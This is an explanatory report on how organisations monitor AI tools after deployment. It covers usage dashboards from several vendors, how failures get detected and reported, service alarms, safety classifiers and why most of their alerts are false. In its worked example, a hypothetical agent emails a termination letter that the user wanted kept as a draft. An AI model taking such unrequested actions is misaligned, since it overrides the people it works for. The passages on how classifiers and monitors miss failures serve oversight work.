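# Adoption dashboards and failure signals: how organisations monitor the AI they use

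## Measuring use and measuring failure

Companies and public bodies that use AI systems usually keep measuring them after launch. They measure use, such as how many employees opened the tool this week and how many prompts they typed, and failure, such as how often the tool gave a wrong or damaging answer or did something nobody had asked for. Software can count use automatically, without any information about whether the work went well. Recording a failure requires a person or another program to judge the output.

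When a customer has auditing switched on, Microsoft automatically creates a log entry for every exchange with Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, and keeps it for 180 days by default. The entry identifies the user, the time, the application and the files or emails that Copilot opened to compose its answer. The fields Microsoft describes also include one for jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get round the model's restrictions, and one for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the assistant inside a document. Another field records whether Copilot's action on a file succeeded, but none of those described records whether its answer was true.

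The same split appears in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, a draft open standard for what software should record when it calls a generative model. The standard recommends recording the model's name, the reason it stopped generating text, and the number of input and output tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Recording the text itself is optional, and OpenTelemetry warns that it probably contains sensitive information. The examples for the error field are technical faults such as a timeout or a server failure, so a false answer that arrives on time leaves the field empty. Once an evaluator has judged an answer's quality, the result goes into a separate kind of record, with room for a score, an explanation and a label such as "correct" or "incorrect".

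### The terms, in one example

A procurement officer at a city council asks an AI assistant how much notice the council must give to end a software contract. The assistant answers 30 days, but the contract requires 90. The council is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the AI system, and the company that built the model is the *developer*.

*Telemetry* is data that software records automatically about its own operation and use, in this case a log entry with the officer's name, the time and the contract file. An *adoption metric* measures how much people use an AI tool, such as the number of active users or prompts per week. A Copilot dashboard shows managers figures like these. The wrong answer adds one prompt to the count, just as a right answer would.

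A *harmful output* is an output that causes or could cause damage, whatever its cause. A plain factual error is enough, so the answer "30 days" was a harmful output once it appeared on the screen. *Misaligned behaviour* is conduct by an AI system that goes against what its user or operator intended or allowed. Misreading a contract is not clearly misaligned behaviour. But suppose the officer had asked the assistant to draft a termination letter and leave it unsent, and the assistant was working as an *agent* (an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending email). Sending the letter would then be misaligned behaviour, even if the letter were entirely correct.

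If a colleague checks the contract before the council relies on the answer, the episode is a *near miss*, a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone caught it or by luck. If nobody checks, the council gives notice too late, the contract renews and the council pays for a year of software it does not want. That is an *incident*, an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) (Perset and Aranda, 2024), makes the same distinction. It classes near misses as "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Its list of harms covers health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, and property, communities or the environment. It in turn counts an organisation's financial loss as harm to property, so the council's loss would qualify.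 It also recognises that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one, as could happen if an assistant misread contracts in fifty offices. Some laws and public databases use different thresholds.

A *user flag* is a report from a person using the system, anything from a thumbs-down to a written complaint. The broader term *failure signal* means any record from which someone could learn that an AI system produced a harmful or misaligned output. Examples would include the officer's thumbs-down, the colleague's correcting email, the supplier's letter refusing the late notice, and the unplanned invoice in the finance system. Most of these records would exist even if nobody connected them with the assistant.

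### The detection chain

Five things have to happen before anyone can respond to the mistake:

1. A failure occurs.
2. A person or a program notices it.
3. Whoever noticed it reports it.
4. Someone recognises that an AI system was involved.
5. The information reaches someone who can act on it, by correcting the tool, warning its users or switching it off.

The council could lose track of the case at any step. The officer may trust the answer and never check the contract. The colleague may correct the date without telling anyone. The finance team may record the extra year as the officer's mistake. Or knowledge of the error may stay within the contracts team, which has no say over the AI tool.

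The arithmetic is simple. Let *a* be the share of failures that someone notices, *b* the share of noticed failures that someone reports, *c* the share of reported failures that someone traces to AI, and *d* the share of those that reach a person with the power to act. The share that survives the whole chain is

S = a × b × c × d

Each share is measured only among the cases that passed the previous step, so the formula holds even when the steps influence one another. If every step keeps 80% of cases, 41% get through all of them. If every step keeps half, about 6% do. An organisation with *N* failures therefore learns of *R* = *N* × *S*, and has to divide *R* by *S* to recover *N*. Twelve reports in a quarter could mean about 29 failures at the 80% rate or 192 at the 50% rate. Without an estimate of *S*, the reports give only a minimum for *N*. Dividing *N* by the number of outputs, which telemetry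 can supply, gives the *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are failures.

The share of failures that someone responsible learns about can't exceed the share that gets through the weakest step. If staff notice one failure in ten, even a flawless reporting system will miss at least nine in ten. A rise in reports can come from more failures or from better reporting of the same number. The waits at each step add up to the *detection delay*, the time between a failure and the moment someone responsible learns of it.

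Epidemiologists have used this kind of calculation for years, because health agencies learn of an infection only if the person is ill enough to see a doctor and the doctor diagnoses and reports it. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014) give a worked example in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those seek care and doctors report 55% of those. About 30% of infections reach the official count, so the true number is roughly 3.4 times the reported one. The gap can be larger in practice. Belgium's surveillance systems recorded 280 cases of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, in 2017. In *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017*, Fastl, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2020) estimated the losses at five steps and multiplied them to get 2,674 cases, with an uncertainty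 interval from 2,425 to 2,965.

Fastl and colleagues could do this because they could estimate each step from hospital records, counts of diagnostic tests and published research. Organisations that deploy AI seldom have comparable data. They also could not borrow a single correction factor from elsewhere, because Gibbons and colleagues found that the factors varied between diseases and between countries, and that the right one often depends on the patient's age and sex. Failures of AI systems probably vary at least as much. People notice an absurd answer at once but may never notice a plausible wrong date, so recorded failures are likely to be a skewed sample of all failures.

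Hospitals offer a closer parallel to an office, since their employees must also notice and record what goes wrong in their own workplace. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) identified 299 harm events among 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. Investigators then asked the hospitals which events they had recorded. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the answers covered 266 events, of which 49% were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems and another 16% were unclear. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that staff often had not regarded the event as harm, because the hospital defined harm narrowly. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured.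 Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of 94 captured events to outside authorities, and HHS OIG found that they had reported 5.

Fifteen events is a small number, and hospitals were answering in 2023 about patients from 2018. The rates will not carry over to AI in offices. Still, the staff were trained and already had reporting systems, and the largest measured loss came at the start, when they decided whether what they had seen counted.

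### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the difficulties that people meet when they monitor AI in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts from industry and academia and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The workshops were not recorded, so the anonymous remarks quoted in the report come from notes. The report is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how many organisations have each problem.

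The report sorts monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What monitoring checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | Whether outputs are of high quality and the system is transparent to people |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse |
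| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wide downstream effects promote human flourishing |

The council's wrong notice period could go under functionality or human factors, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. None of the categories includes measuring adoption. They limit monitoring to the AI system and the parts that interact with it directly, and they name adoption as an example of what falls outside. They seem to have been thinking mainly of the spread of AI through the economy, and records of how people use a system do count under human factors, as evidence about the interaction. But a count of users alone would not be monitoring in their sense.

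Many of the difficulties fit somewhere on the detection chain. A failure is hard to notice when there is nothing to check the output against. Participants complained that they lacked *ground truth*, a trusted set of correct answers. The report cites research by Dolin and colleagues that describes such answers as often delayed, costly or unavailable once a system is in use. In the council's case, the correct answer is in a clause of the contract, but finding it means opening the contract, which the officer was using the assistant to avoid.

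Telemetry might help here. The report lists its underuse as a gap, based on one participant's remark that people should think harder about what it reveals about usage patterns. If an employee rephrases the same question four times, the log shows that something went wrong, but the log alone doesn't show whether the answers were bad or the question was vague. Employers have no log at all when staff use AI services on personal accounts and devices, which participants also raised as a problem.

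Reporting failures takes effort. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. If so, the number of complaints would understate the number of failures, while the share of bad ratings would overstate how often the tool fails. Rao and colleagues also cite Dai and colleagues, who point out that people may not report failures because reporting is too burdensome or because they do not know they can.

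Later in the reporting process, participants did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They asked what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly, and who could act on a finding. That specialists were asking such basic questions suggests that cases are lost in the last steps even when someone has noticed and reported a problem.

Incentives affect every step. Participants said that monitoring features depend on customers wanting to pay for them, that makers and deployers have little obligation to worry about harm to people, and that organisations have no particular reason to report incidents. Some parties benefit from withholding information that would be useful to everyone else. Even those willing to do the work can face delays. One participant described waiting months for permission to run a human-subjects study that was exempt from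 full ethical review.

Participants also named Goodhart's law as a general hazard of measurement. The law holds that a measure of success stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

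The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where data are already available. It is named after a joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlamp although he lost them in a dark alley. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues tested a version of the effect in a laboratory game. They found that revealing the value of one middling option made groups 56% less likely to find the best one.

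That game was about choosing projects, so we can infer little about AI monitoring from the size of its effect. But the same problem can arise with adoption metrics. Staff can meet a target for weekly active users by typing pointless prompts, and a manager who sees that figure every morning has less reason to read the contracts.

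## What adoption dashboards record

The active-user figure that a manager sees starts as a log entry. When the procurement officer asks Copilot about the notice period, Microsoft's software records the event and matches it to the officer's licence, whether or not anyone reads the answer. It then counts the officer as an active user, adds the officer to a team total and compares that total with those of other teams and companies.

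### From the log to the chart

The Copilot Dashboard is part of Viva Insights, Microsoft's product for analysing how staff work. Its main view covers employees with a Copilot licence, and a separate view covers those without one who use Copilot Chat, the basic chatbot.

Microsoft defines active users as employees who "performed at least one Copilot activity in the previous 28 days". The activity can happen in Teams, Outlook, Word, Excel, PowerPoint, OneNote, Loop or Copilot Chat, but it has to be intentional. When Word summarises a document unasked, Microsoft counts an action only if the user views the summary. The officer could ask one question about the contract, give up on Copilot that afternoon and still count as an active user for most of the next month. Executives usually see the number of active users as a percentage of licence holders.

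Other figures describe how often people use Copilot. By default the dashboard groups employees by whether they used it one to five, six to ten, or eleven or more times in a period. It also shows in how many of the past four weeks they used it. *Returning users* took at least one action in both the current period and the one before, and the viewer can set the period to a week or a month. Per-app figures count people, so an officer who drafts one document in Word and summarises three others appears once in Word's total.

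The dashboard then groups employees by management line, department or job function, using the customer's staff directory. It hides any group below a minimum size to protect privacy. The data refresh daily but can be up to six days late.

Microsoft's internal benchmark estimates a team's expected level of use from its mix of roles and the level of use among similar employees elsewhere in the organisation. Suppose 60% of a procurement team are buyers and 40% are analysts, and that in the rest of the council 50% of buyers and 80% of analysts are active. The expected figure is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80% = 62%. Microsoft's *Benchmarks to compare Copilot adoption coming to Copilot Dashboard* (zachminers, 2025) describes the external benchmarks, which compare a company's percentage of active users with the top 10% and top 25% of companies. The comparison can include all companies or only those of similar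 industry, size and region. Every group contains at least 20 companies, and Microsoft blurs the numbers so that nobody can work out a single company's figure.

Customers can also compare app use and returning users internally, but there is no benchmark for errors. A council with 55% active users may learn that the top quarter of its peers are well above that figure, but not whether those peers get better answers.

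The dashboard also converts activity into time and money. Microsoft credits six minutes of "Copilot assisted hours" for each search, summary or drafting action. That figure comes from two studies, one in which 163 knowledge workers retrieved information six minutes faster with Copilot and another in which 147 wrote a blog post six minutes faster. Microsoft calls the results broad approximations. The dashboard then multiplies the hours by a default hourly rate of $72 to calculate "assisted value".

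The published formula credits the council with six minutes, or $7.20, for the officer's question and does not count the unwanted year of software. If the officer asked again because the first answer looked odd, the formula would add another $7.20. It would also credit six minutes for "How do you feel today, Copilot?", which Microsoft gives as an example of a miscellaneous prompt.

### The same counts, for agents

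Microsoft (2025) announced a separate dashboard for agents that counts active agents, the people using them, the responses they give, the credits (Microsoft's billing unit) they use and the users who return. It ranks agents by users, responses or credits. Microsoft planned to release a version for managers, covering their own teams, in September 2026 (Microsoft, *Agent 365 dashboard for managers*, 2026).

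IT administrators get somewhat more information. According to Microsoft, the agent overview in their admin centre adds the total hours that agents have run and several warning lists. "Agents at risk" gathers severe findings from Microsoft's security products. "Agents with exceptions" lists agents that had errors in their conversations. A third list shows agents without owners, which matters because someone who discovers a fault needs to know who can fix it.

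Suppose the council's agent emails the termination letter that the officer wanted to keep as a draft. The dashboard adds a user, a response and a little running time to the agent's totals. The agent probably doesn't appear in the list of exceptions, because the email went out without a technical error. It would appear in the security list only if one of the security products rated the email a severe risk, which is unlikely for a polite letter to an existing supplier.

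### Where vendors keep information about quality

In February 2024 a forum user, SherisaReed, commented on a Microsoft event page (Heather_Poulsen, 2024) to ask for a count of thumbs-down ratings, because 100 people using Copilot in Excel might be benefiting from it or might be frustrated. Two years later Microsoft (2026) announced a "satisfaction rate" for the dashboard, which is the share of all ratings over 28 days that are thumbs-up. The dashboard shows the rate only when at least five people have given at least 30 ratings between them.

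Showing satisfaction alongside use is a real improvement. Where a group shows high use and low satisfaction, Microsoft suggests that its members may be struggling and could need "targeted enablement", which in practice means training. That may be right, but the tool may also be giving them wrong answers, in which case more training in how to use it won't help much.

The dashboard can also display staff surveys. Microsoft's four recommended statements cover whether Copilot improves quality, reduces mental effort, speeds up tasks and makes people more productive, but not whether it got something wrong. Staff have more room to report errors in free-text answers, which Microsoft's *Measure Copilot sentiment in the Copilot Dashboard with Viva Pulse* (2026) said would be added to the dashboard by August 2026.

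Microsoft's most detailed quality data is in Copilot Studio, which customers use to build their own agents. According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, an AI system scores a sample of answers as good or poor, based on their completeness, their relevance and whether they rest on their sources. Copilot Studio also shows ratings, user sentiment and how sessions ended. An executive who opens only the adoption charts will see none of this. Even people who build agents lack some of it, because Copilot Studio doesn't support thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions for agents that run inside Microsoft 365 Copilot.

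If an agent uses generative AI to plan its steps, a session can end as "Resolved implied" when it times out while the agent is not waiting for the user's input. The session would therefore look like a success whether an officer believed the answer "30 days" and closed the window, or saw that it was nonsense and went to find the contract.

OpenAI keeps usage and conversation records further apart. *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* defines a weekly active user as someone who sent at least one message in the latest complete week, from Sunday to Saturday. Customers can compare three ratios with the median for their industry: the share of seats in use, weekly users per activated user, and messages per weekly user. Information on quality comes from optional surveys, in which staff say whether ChatGPT has improved their work. Conversation text is in a separate compliance system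 for auditors and lawyers. OpenAI keeps those logs for 30 days, and the council's unplanned invoice could easily arrive later than that, so a customer who wants older logs has to download them continuously.

Anthropic's analytics for its Claude models have a similar division. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* lists weekly active members, sessions, spending and estimated time saved, along with optional surveys. Its *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API* explains that conversation content is available only through a compliance interface. For Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic also reports how often users accept the agent's suggested edits. This acceptance rate is closer to a judgement of quality than a message count is, but it records what the programmer thought at the time, not whether the code worked.

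Google's reports on Gemini, its assistant for office software, mostly show how often people use it. Google's *Review Gemini usage in your organization* lists active users, uses per app and people who have reached their usage limits, but no measure of whether the answers were good.

| Product | Main count of users | Quality information beside it | Where fuller records are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Dashboard | One action in 28 days | Thumbs-up share, staff surveys | Copilot Studio, for agents that customers build there |
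| ChatGPT Enterprise | One message in a calendar week | Optional staff surveys | Compliance system, kept for 30 days |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Weekly active members | Optional staff surveys, acceptance rate for code | Compliance interface (Enterprise) |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Active users over 7, 28 or 90 days | None listed | Audit logs of use |

### When errors rise fivefold

Suppose a company has 1,000 Copilot users who each ask 20 questions a week, or 20,000 in total. A model update raises the share of wrong answers from 1% to 5%. Wrong answers go from 200 a week to 1,000, but if nobody notices, every usage figure stays the same.

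If people do notice, some of them will try again. Let *Q* be the number of questions, *e* the error rate and *r* the share of wrong answers that users spot and ask about again. If a repeated question fails as often as a new one, each round of asking produces *e* × *r* as many requests as the round before it, and the total number of requests *T* is

T = Q + Q(er) + Q(er)² + … = Q / (1 − er)

Say users spot half of the wrong answers and always retry, so that *r* = 0.5. The table shows one week at each error rate, applying Microsoft's figures of six minutes and $72 an hour to every request. The satisfaction row also assumes that people rate one answer in a hundred, with a thumbs-down for each error they spot and a thumbs-up for everything else.

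| Weekly figure | 1% errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Returning users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests | 20,101 | 20,513 |
| Assisted hours | 2,010 | 2,051 |
| Assisted value | $144,700 | $147,700 |
| Satisfaction rate, once settled | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| Wrong answers (not on the dashboard) | 201 | 1,026 |
| Wrong answers nobody spots (not on the dashboard) | 101 | 513 |

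Although the tool has become much worse, its estimated value has risen by about $3,000 a week. That is an increase of only 2%, which is too small to prompt an investigation. Even if users spotted and retried every wrong answer, requests would rise by about 4%, which could still be mistaken for ordinary growth.

The satisfaction rate is the only figure that moves in the right direction, falling after the update. Across the whole company, it would rest on about 800 ratings in 28 days, and thumbs-down would rise from about 4 to about 20, a change that an analyst watching the dashboard could see. But because the rate covers 28 days, it would have fallen only to about 99% a week after the update. The manager of a team of 20 would see no rate, because the team would produce about 16 ratings in four weeks, too few for the dashboard to show one.

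These results depend on people continuing to use the tool. Some will use it less when it fails, which lowers the counts. An average user in this example would spot one wrong answer every two weeks, up from one every ten weeks. That might put some people off, and a modest drop in use could cancel out the retries and leave the counts flat.

### Rankings and targets

Vendors also make it easy to compare individuals. OpenAI's per-user export contains names, email addresses and each person's rank by messages sent. The company added more analytics in June 2026, and *OpenAI introduces enhanced usage analytics, AI spending controls for ChatGPT Enterprise* (Singh, 2026) reports that they let organisations identify their top users. Anthropic gives Claude Code a leaderboard of ten people, ranked by lines of code or by pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a shared codebase). Anthropic says its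 data interface can also rank users by tokens consumed or money spent.

Google grades people by how often they used Gemini over 28 days. Four uses or fewer is "Low" and five or more is "Medium". "High" requires at least 20 uses and a place among the top 10% of people who used Gemini at all, so no more than 10% of users can be "High" at once, however much everyone uses it.

Microsoft is more cautious about identifying individuals. Its dashboard shows data by group. Microsoft's *Data export public preview for Copilot metrics in the Copilot dashboard* (2025) introduced an export that replaces names with coded identifiers but still contains a row for each person in each week.

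The vendors present rankings as a way to find helpful colleagues. Google suggests that heavy users pass on tips and that light users get training, and Anthropic makes much the same suggestion. These are sensible uses. The difficulty begins if an employer turns the same numbers into a target or puts them into performance reviews, because Goodhart's law applies here with very little resistance. Pointless prompts are only one way to raise the counts:

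- Splitting a request into five messages improves a person's rank in ChatGPT.
- Pasting in long documents, or leaving an agent to run, consumes more tokens.
- Accepting Claude Code's suggestions and then deleting them adds to "lines of code accepted", because Anthropic does not subtract later deletions.
- One line written by Claude Code is enough for a merged pull request to count as AI-assisted.

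Padding of this kind wastes money and makes usage counts even less useful for detecting failure. If staff send prompts to meet a target, use won't fall even after they have stopped trusting the answers. Targets also reward staff for prompting again instead of checking the source. An officer can climb the ranking by asking Copilot three more times, but the ten minutes it takes to check the notice period in the contract don't appear in any usage count.

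### Use that escapes the count

A dashboard can count only activity logged under the organisation's own account. If a council officer pastes a contract into a chatbot on a personal account, the vendor logs the request under that account, and any wrong answer enters the council's work with no record that AI was involved.

A dashboard that covers only the approved tool can mislead an organisation about both use and failures. If 40% of staff actively use that tool, another 30% may use something else. If the approved tool gets worse and people switch to personal accounts, the dashboard shows AI use falling when total use hasn't changed. A failure rate estimated from the approved tool's logs also leaves out the tools the organisation controls least.

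Dashboards can miss even approved use. Anthropic says its Analytics API returns no data on Claude Code for customers who run it through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Microsoft has been filling some gaps in its own reporting. *Broader access to M365 Copilot Chat insights* (2025) describes a March 2026 rollout that extends figures on unlicensed use of Copilot Chat to customers with as few as one paid licence. Customers can also connect outside platforms to Microsoft's agent registry, which then lists agents from other vendors.

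An employer needs security software on the device to detect tools that nobody approved. Collab365's *Microsoft adds dashboard and shadow detection for AI agents in M365* describes a preview feature, from May 2026, designed to find and block unauthorised agents running on staff computers. It would not detect a question typed into a personal phone, and blocking agents on work computers may lead some staff to use their phones instead.

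### What falling use can reveal

The dashboards are still good for what vendors mainly sell them for, deciding where to spend money and effort. In its guide, OpenAI tells customers to read the figures as a funnel. If the company bought more seats than it has assigned, the problem is in the setup. If people have seats but never start, they may need an introduction. If they start and don't come back, something has gone wrong later. Spending limits serve a similar purpose. OpenAI lets administrators set a default credit limit, vary it by group and raise it for individuals, who can explain why they need more.

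Adoption dashboards also help once someone has found a fault by other means. If the council learns that its contracts agent misreads notice periods, the agent dashboard shows roughly how many people used it over the past four weeks, which gives some idea of how many contracts to recheck.

It is less clear that usage figures can reveal the fault in the first place. Anthropic tells customers that dips in use "may indicate friction or issues", which is reasonable, since people do abandon tools that waste their time. If one department's use halves in the month after an update while every other department's stays the same, someone should ask why.

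The standard measures respond weakly when people use a tool less. A person who used Copilot 80 times last month and once this month still counts as an active and returning user. Only the intensity figures would show the change. Use can also fall for many reasons other than a problem with the tool. Microsoft mentions seasonality, changes of role and reorganisation.

Sometimes a dashboard's figures are wrong. Microsoft underestimated assisted hours from 6 September to 3 November 2025 and could not correct the figures because it had lost the data. A separate fault made it undercount email drafts and summaries from June 2025 to February 2026. A manager who saw assisted hours fall in autumn 2025 could have mistaken a bug in the dashboard for a decline in quality and spent weeks investigating it.

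Ordinary licence management can erase the signal that people have stopped using a tool. A company might have 1,000 Copilot licences, 200 of them held by people who have given up on the tool, leaving 80% active. It would be sensible to take back the idle licences, and Microsoft uses its dashboard to encourage customers to give unused licences to people who want them. But when employees lose a Copilot licence and have no separate Viva Insights licence, Microsoft removes them from the adoption figures for past periods as well as future ones. The dashboard would then show 800 active users out of 800, with no trace of the people who gave up or the decline in use.

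Unused output looks like a better clue, because it reflects what people did with the answers. Claude Code comes closest to offering this. Anthropic reports the lines of code that programmers accepted, and separately the lines that ended up in merged pull requests. If a team accepts 10,000 lines in a month and merges 6,000, the other 4,000 may have been bad code that somebody deleted. But they may also be in a pull request that nobody has merged yet, or be lines that Anthropic doesn't count. It leaves out trivial lines, such as those with only a bracket, code that a programmer has changed by more than 20%, and code in repositories outside github.com. Someone would have to look at the missing lines to find out why they are missing.

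The 6,000 merged lines are a bigger worry because nobody objected to them, so any errors they contain can cause harm.

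## Automated alarms and automated review of conversations

People don't complain about errors they haven't noticed, so a company that wants to find those errors has to examine what its AI system produces. Software can do part of that work. Service alarms go off when the system is slow or broken. Classifiers score each prompt or answer as it passes through. Another AI model reviews stored conversations, sometimes weeks later.

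The procurement officer's answer, "30 days" where the contract requires 90, is a hard case for all of them.

| Method | What it examines | What it can find | Would it find "30 days"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service alarm | Response times, crashes, error codes | Outages, overload, expired passwords | No |
| Classifier | The text of one prompt or answer | Kinds of content its makers defined in advance | Only if it also receives the right clause |
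| Later review | Whole conversations, often many at once | Repeated patterns, users' complaints, misuse across accounts | Perhaps, if the contract is in the conversation and someone asks about errors |

### Service alarms

A service alarm begins with telemetry, the software's record of how long each request took and whether it failed. A monitor counts the failures over a set period. If the count exceeds a limit that an engineer chose, the monitor opens a ticket, and an engineer on call looks for the cause. Some monitors also send a test request every few minutes to check that the service responds at all.

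*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor at Microsoft that opened a high-severity ticket whenever more than 4% of calls to a service failed within 60 minutes. The monitor attached a count of each type of failure, which in one incident led the engineer to an application whose secret keys had expired.

A wrong answer that arrives on time does not change any of these measurements, and it leaves OpenTelemetry's error field empty. Alarms can catch malformed answers, because a program that expects a date and receives a paragraph will usually report an error, but a false date in the right format will not trigger one.

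### What Microsoft's tickets show

Chen and colleagues compared tickets from Microsoft's generative AI services with those from its other cloud services. In their study, an "incident" is a service problem for which a person or a monitor opened a ticket, whether or not anyone was harmed.

The researchers took resolved or mitigated tickets from June 2020 to February 2024. They classed a ticket as generative AI if it belonged to a service such as Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, or if its title contained a term such as "GPT" or "LLM". They found hundreds of thousands of these tickets and collected the same number from other services. Because of company policy, the paper omits the actual counts and gives repair times in unexplained "time units".

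| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents that people detected | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-detected incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

People found nearly three times as large a share of the incidents in generative AI as in other services. Chen and colleagues offer two reasons: 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. They also mention that users often had to report invalid answers themselves. The study can't separate these causes. If immaturity explains most of the gap, the gap may have narrowed since February 2024. But better conventional monitoring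 would do little to catch answers that are fluent and wrong.

Relying on people to detect incidents also slowed repairs. Tickets from monitors usually named the failing service in the title, and 90.7% of them went to the right team first time. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the tickets from people. But this only partly explains why AI incidents took longer to repair than other incidents, because they took longer whoever detected them and however severe they were.

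To study symptoms and causes, the researchers read a much smaller set of tickets by hand, all of them for real, high-severity incidents with a detailed explanation of the cause. Two researchers labelled the tickets independently and agreed almost perfectly, although the agreement they report comes from the best of several rounds. In this set, 49.8% of incidents were slow or degraded service, 35.7% were failed deployments and 14.5% were "invalid inference", meaning the model ran normally but returned a bad result. Most of the invalid results were poor-quality content (10.7% of all incidents in the set). The rest (3.8%) came from content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

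The 14.5% figure describes only severe incidents that somebody had already noticed and explained, so it doesn't measure the share of answers that are wrong or the share of all AI incidents. One cause the researchers mention is faulty graphics chips, which can make a model produce gibberish that users report. The officer who believes "30 days" has no reason to open a ticket. Even if the council complained later, one customer's bad answer would probably not count as a severe incident for a cloud provider.

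The 38.3% has a similar limit, because it covers only detected incidents. Imagine 1,000 incidents, of which monitors catch 400 and people catch 248. People then account for 38.3% of detected incidents, and 352 remain undetected. The percentage would be the same if those 352 had never happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure as a sign of systemic gaps in automated coverage. The figure does show that gaps exist, but not how large they are. The study behind it also has no data on what happened to the people who used the answers.

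### Classifiers

A classifier is a program, often a language model, that scores a text for a property, such as how likely it is to contain instructions for making a weapon. The developer chooses a cut-off, and when a text scores above it, the system can block the text or queue it for review.

Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers combine classifiers of different speeds. Fast ones screen prompts and answers while the user waits, and slower, more expensive ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged. Other monitors periodically search batches of logs for failures that the fast classifiers can't detect. Blocking a harmful answer requires a decision within about a second, so a slower, better decision may come too late to prevent the harm.

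A classifier for weapons or self-harm will correctly give the officer's question a low score. Finding the error requires a classifier that compares the answer with its source. If it receives the clause that requires 90 days, it has a good chance of flagging "30 days". But if the assistant had opened an old version of the contract with a 30-day notice period, the answer would match its source and pass the check.

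Chen and colleagues list three ways to detect invalid answers automatically: asking the model to judge its own answer, training another model on examples that people have labelled, and asking the same question several times to see whether the answers agree. They considered none of these methods fully effective or cheap enough. Models have improved since, but asking repeatedly still can't expose an error that the model makes every time.

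Anthropic has published some evidence on how its safety classifiers fail. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning a random sample of conversations were, from 1 to 5. They grouped the conversations by topic and compared each group's average rating with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated fairly well (0.71, where 1 is perfect), and the researchers looked for mistakes in the groups where they diverged.

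The classifiers raised false alerts about people who wanted help with their CVs, possibly because a CV is full of personal details and so resembles an attempt to track someone. They also flagged programming questions about networks and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged 31% of a group of conversations about "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. A missed conversation did not necessarily contain a harmful answer, since Claude may have refused the request.

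Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct for this comparison. They had some reason to, since the ratings correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of 200 conversations. But this method won't find harmful conversations that both Claude and the classifiers label harmless.

### Why most alerts about rare failures are false

An imaginary classifier reviews 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1 in every 1,300 contains a failure. Researchers at Anthropic estimated roughly this rate for one severe form of disempowerment in Claude conversations. The classifier flags 95% of the failures (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 1% of the conversations without a failure (its *false-positive rate*).

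- Failures: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 769
- True alerts: 769 × 95% ≈ 731
- False alerts: 999,231 × 1% ≈ 9,992
- Share of alerts that are real: 731 ÷ (731 + 9,992) ≈ 7%

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

P = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Perfect sensitivity would hardly help, because it would add only 38 true alerts to nearly 10,000 false ones. Almost all the improvement has to come from reducing *f*. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a person needs five minutes to check each alert.

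| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share real | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 731 | 9,992 | 7% | 894 |
| 0.1% | 731 | 999 | 42% | 144 |
| 0.01% | 731 | 100 | 88% | 69 |

This is much worse than the 11.0% false-alarm rate in Microsoft's AI services, but the two percentages have different denominators. Microsoft's rate is a share of alarms, and the equivalent figure in the first row would be 93%. A false-positive rate is a share of all harmless conversations, which are very numerous. A tool advertised as having "99% accuracy" may therefore produce alerts that are nearly all false.

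The number of alerts is also a poor guide to whether failures are becoming more common. If failures doubled to 1 in 650, alerts in the first row would rise from 10,723 to 11,446, or about 7%. A slightly busier month or more conversations about Dungeons & Dragons could have the same effect.

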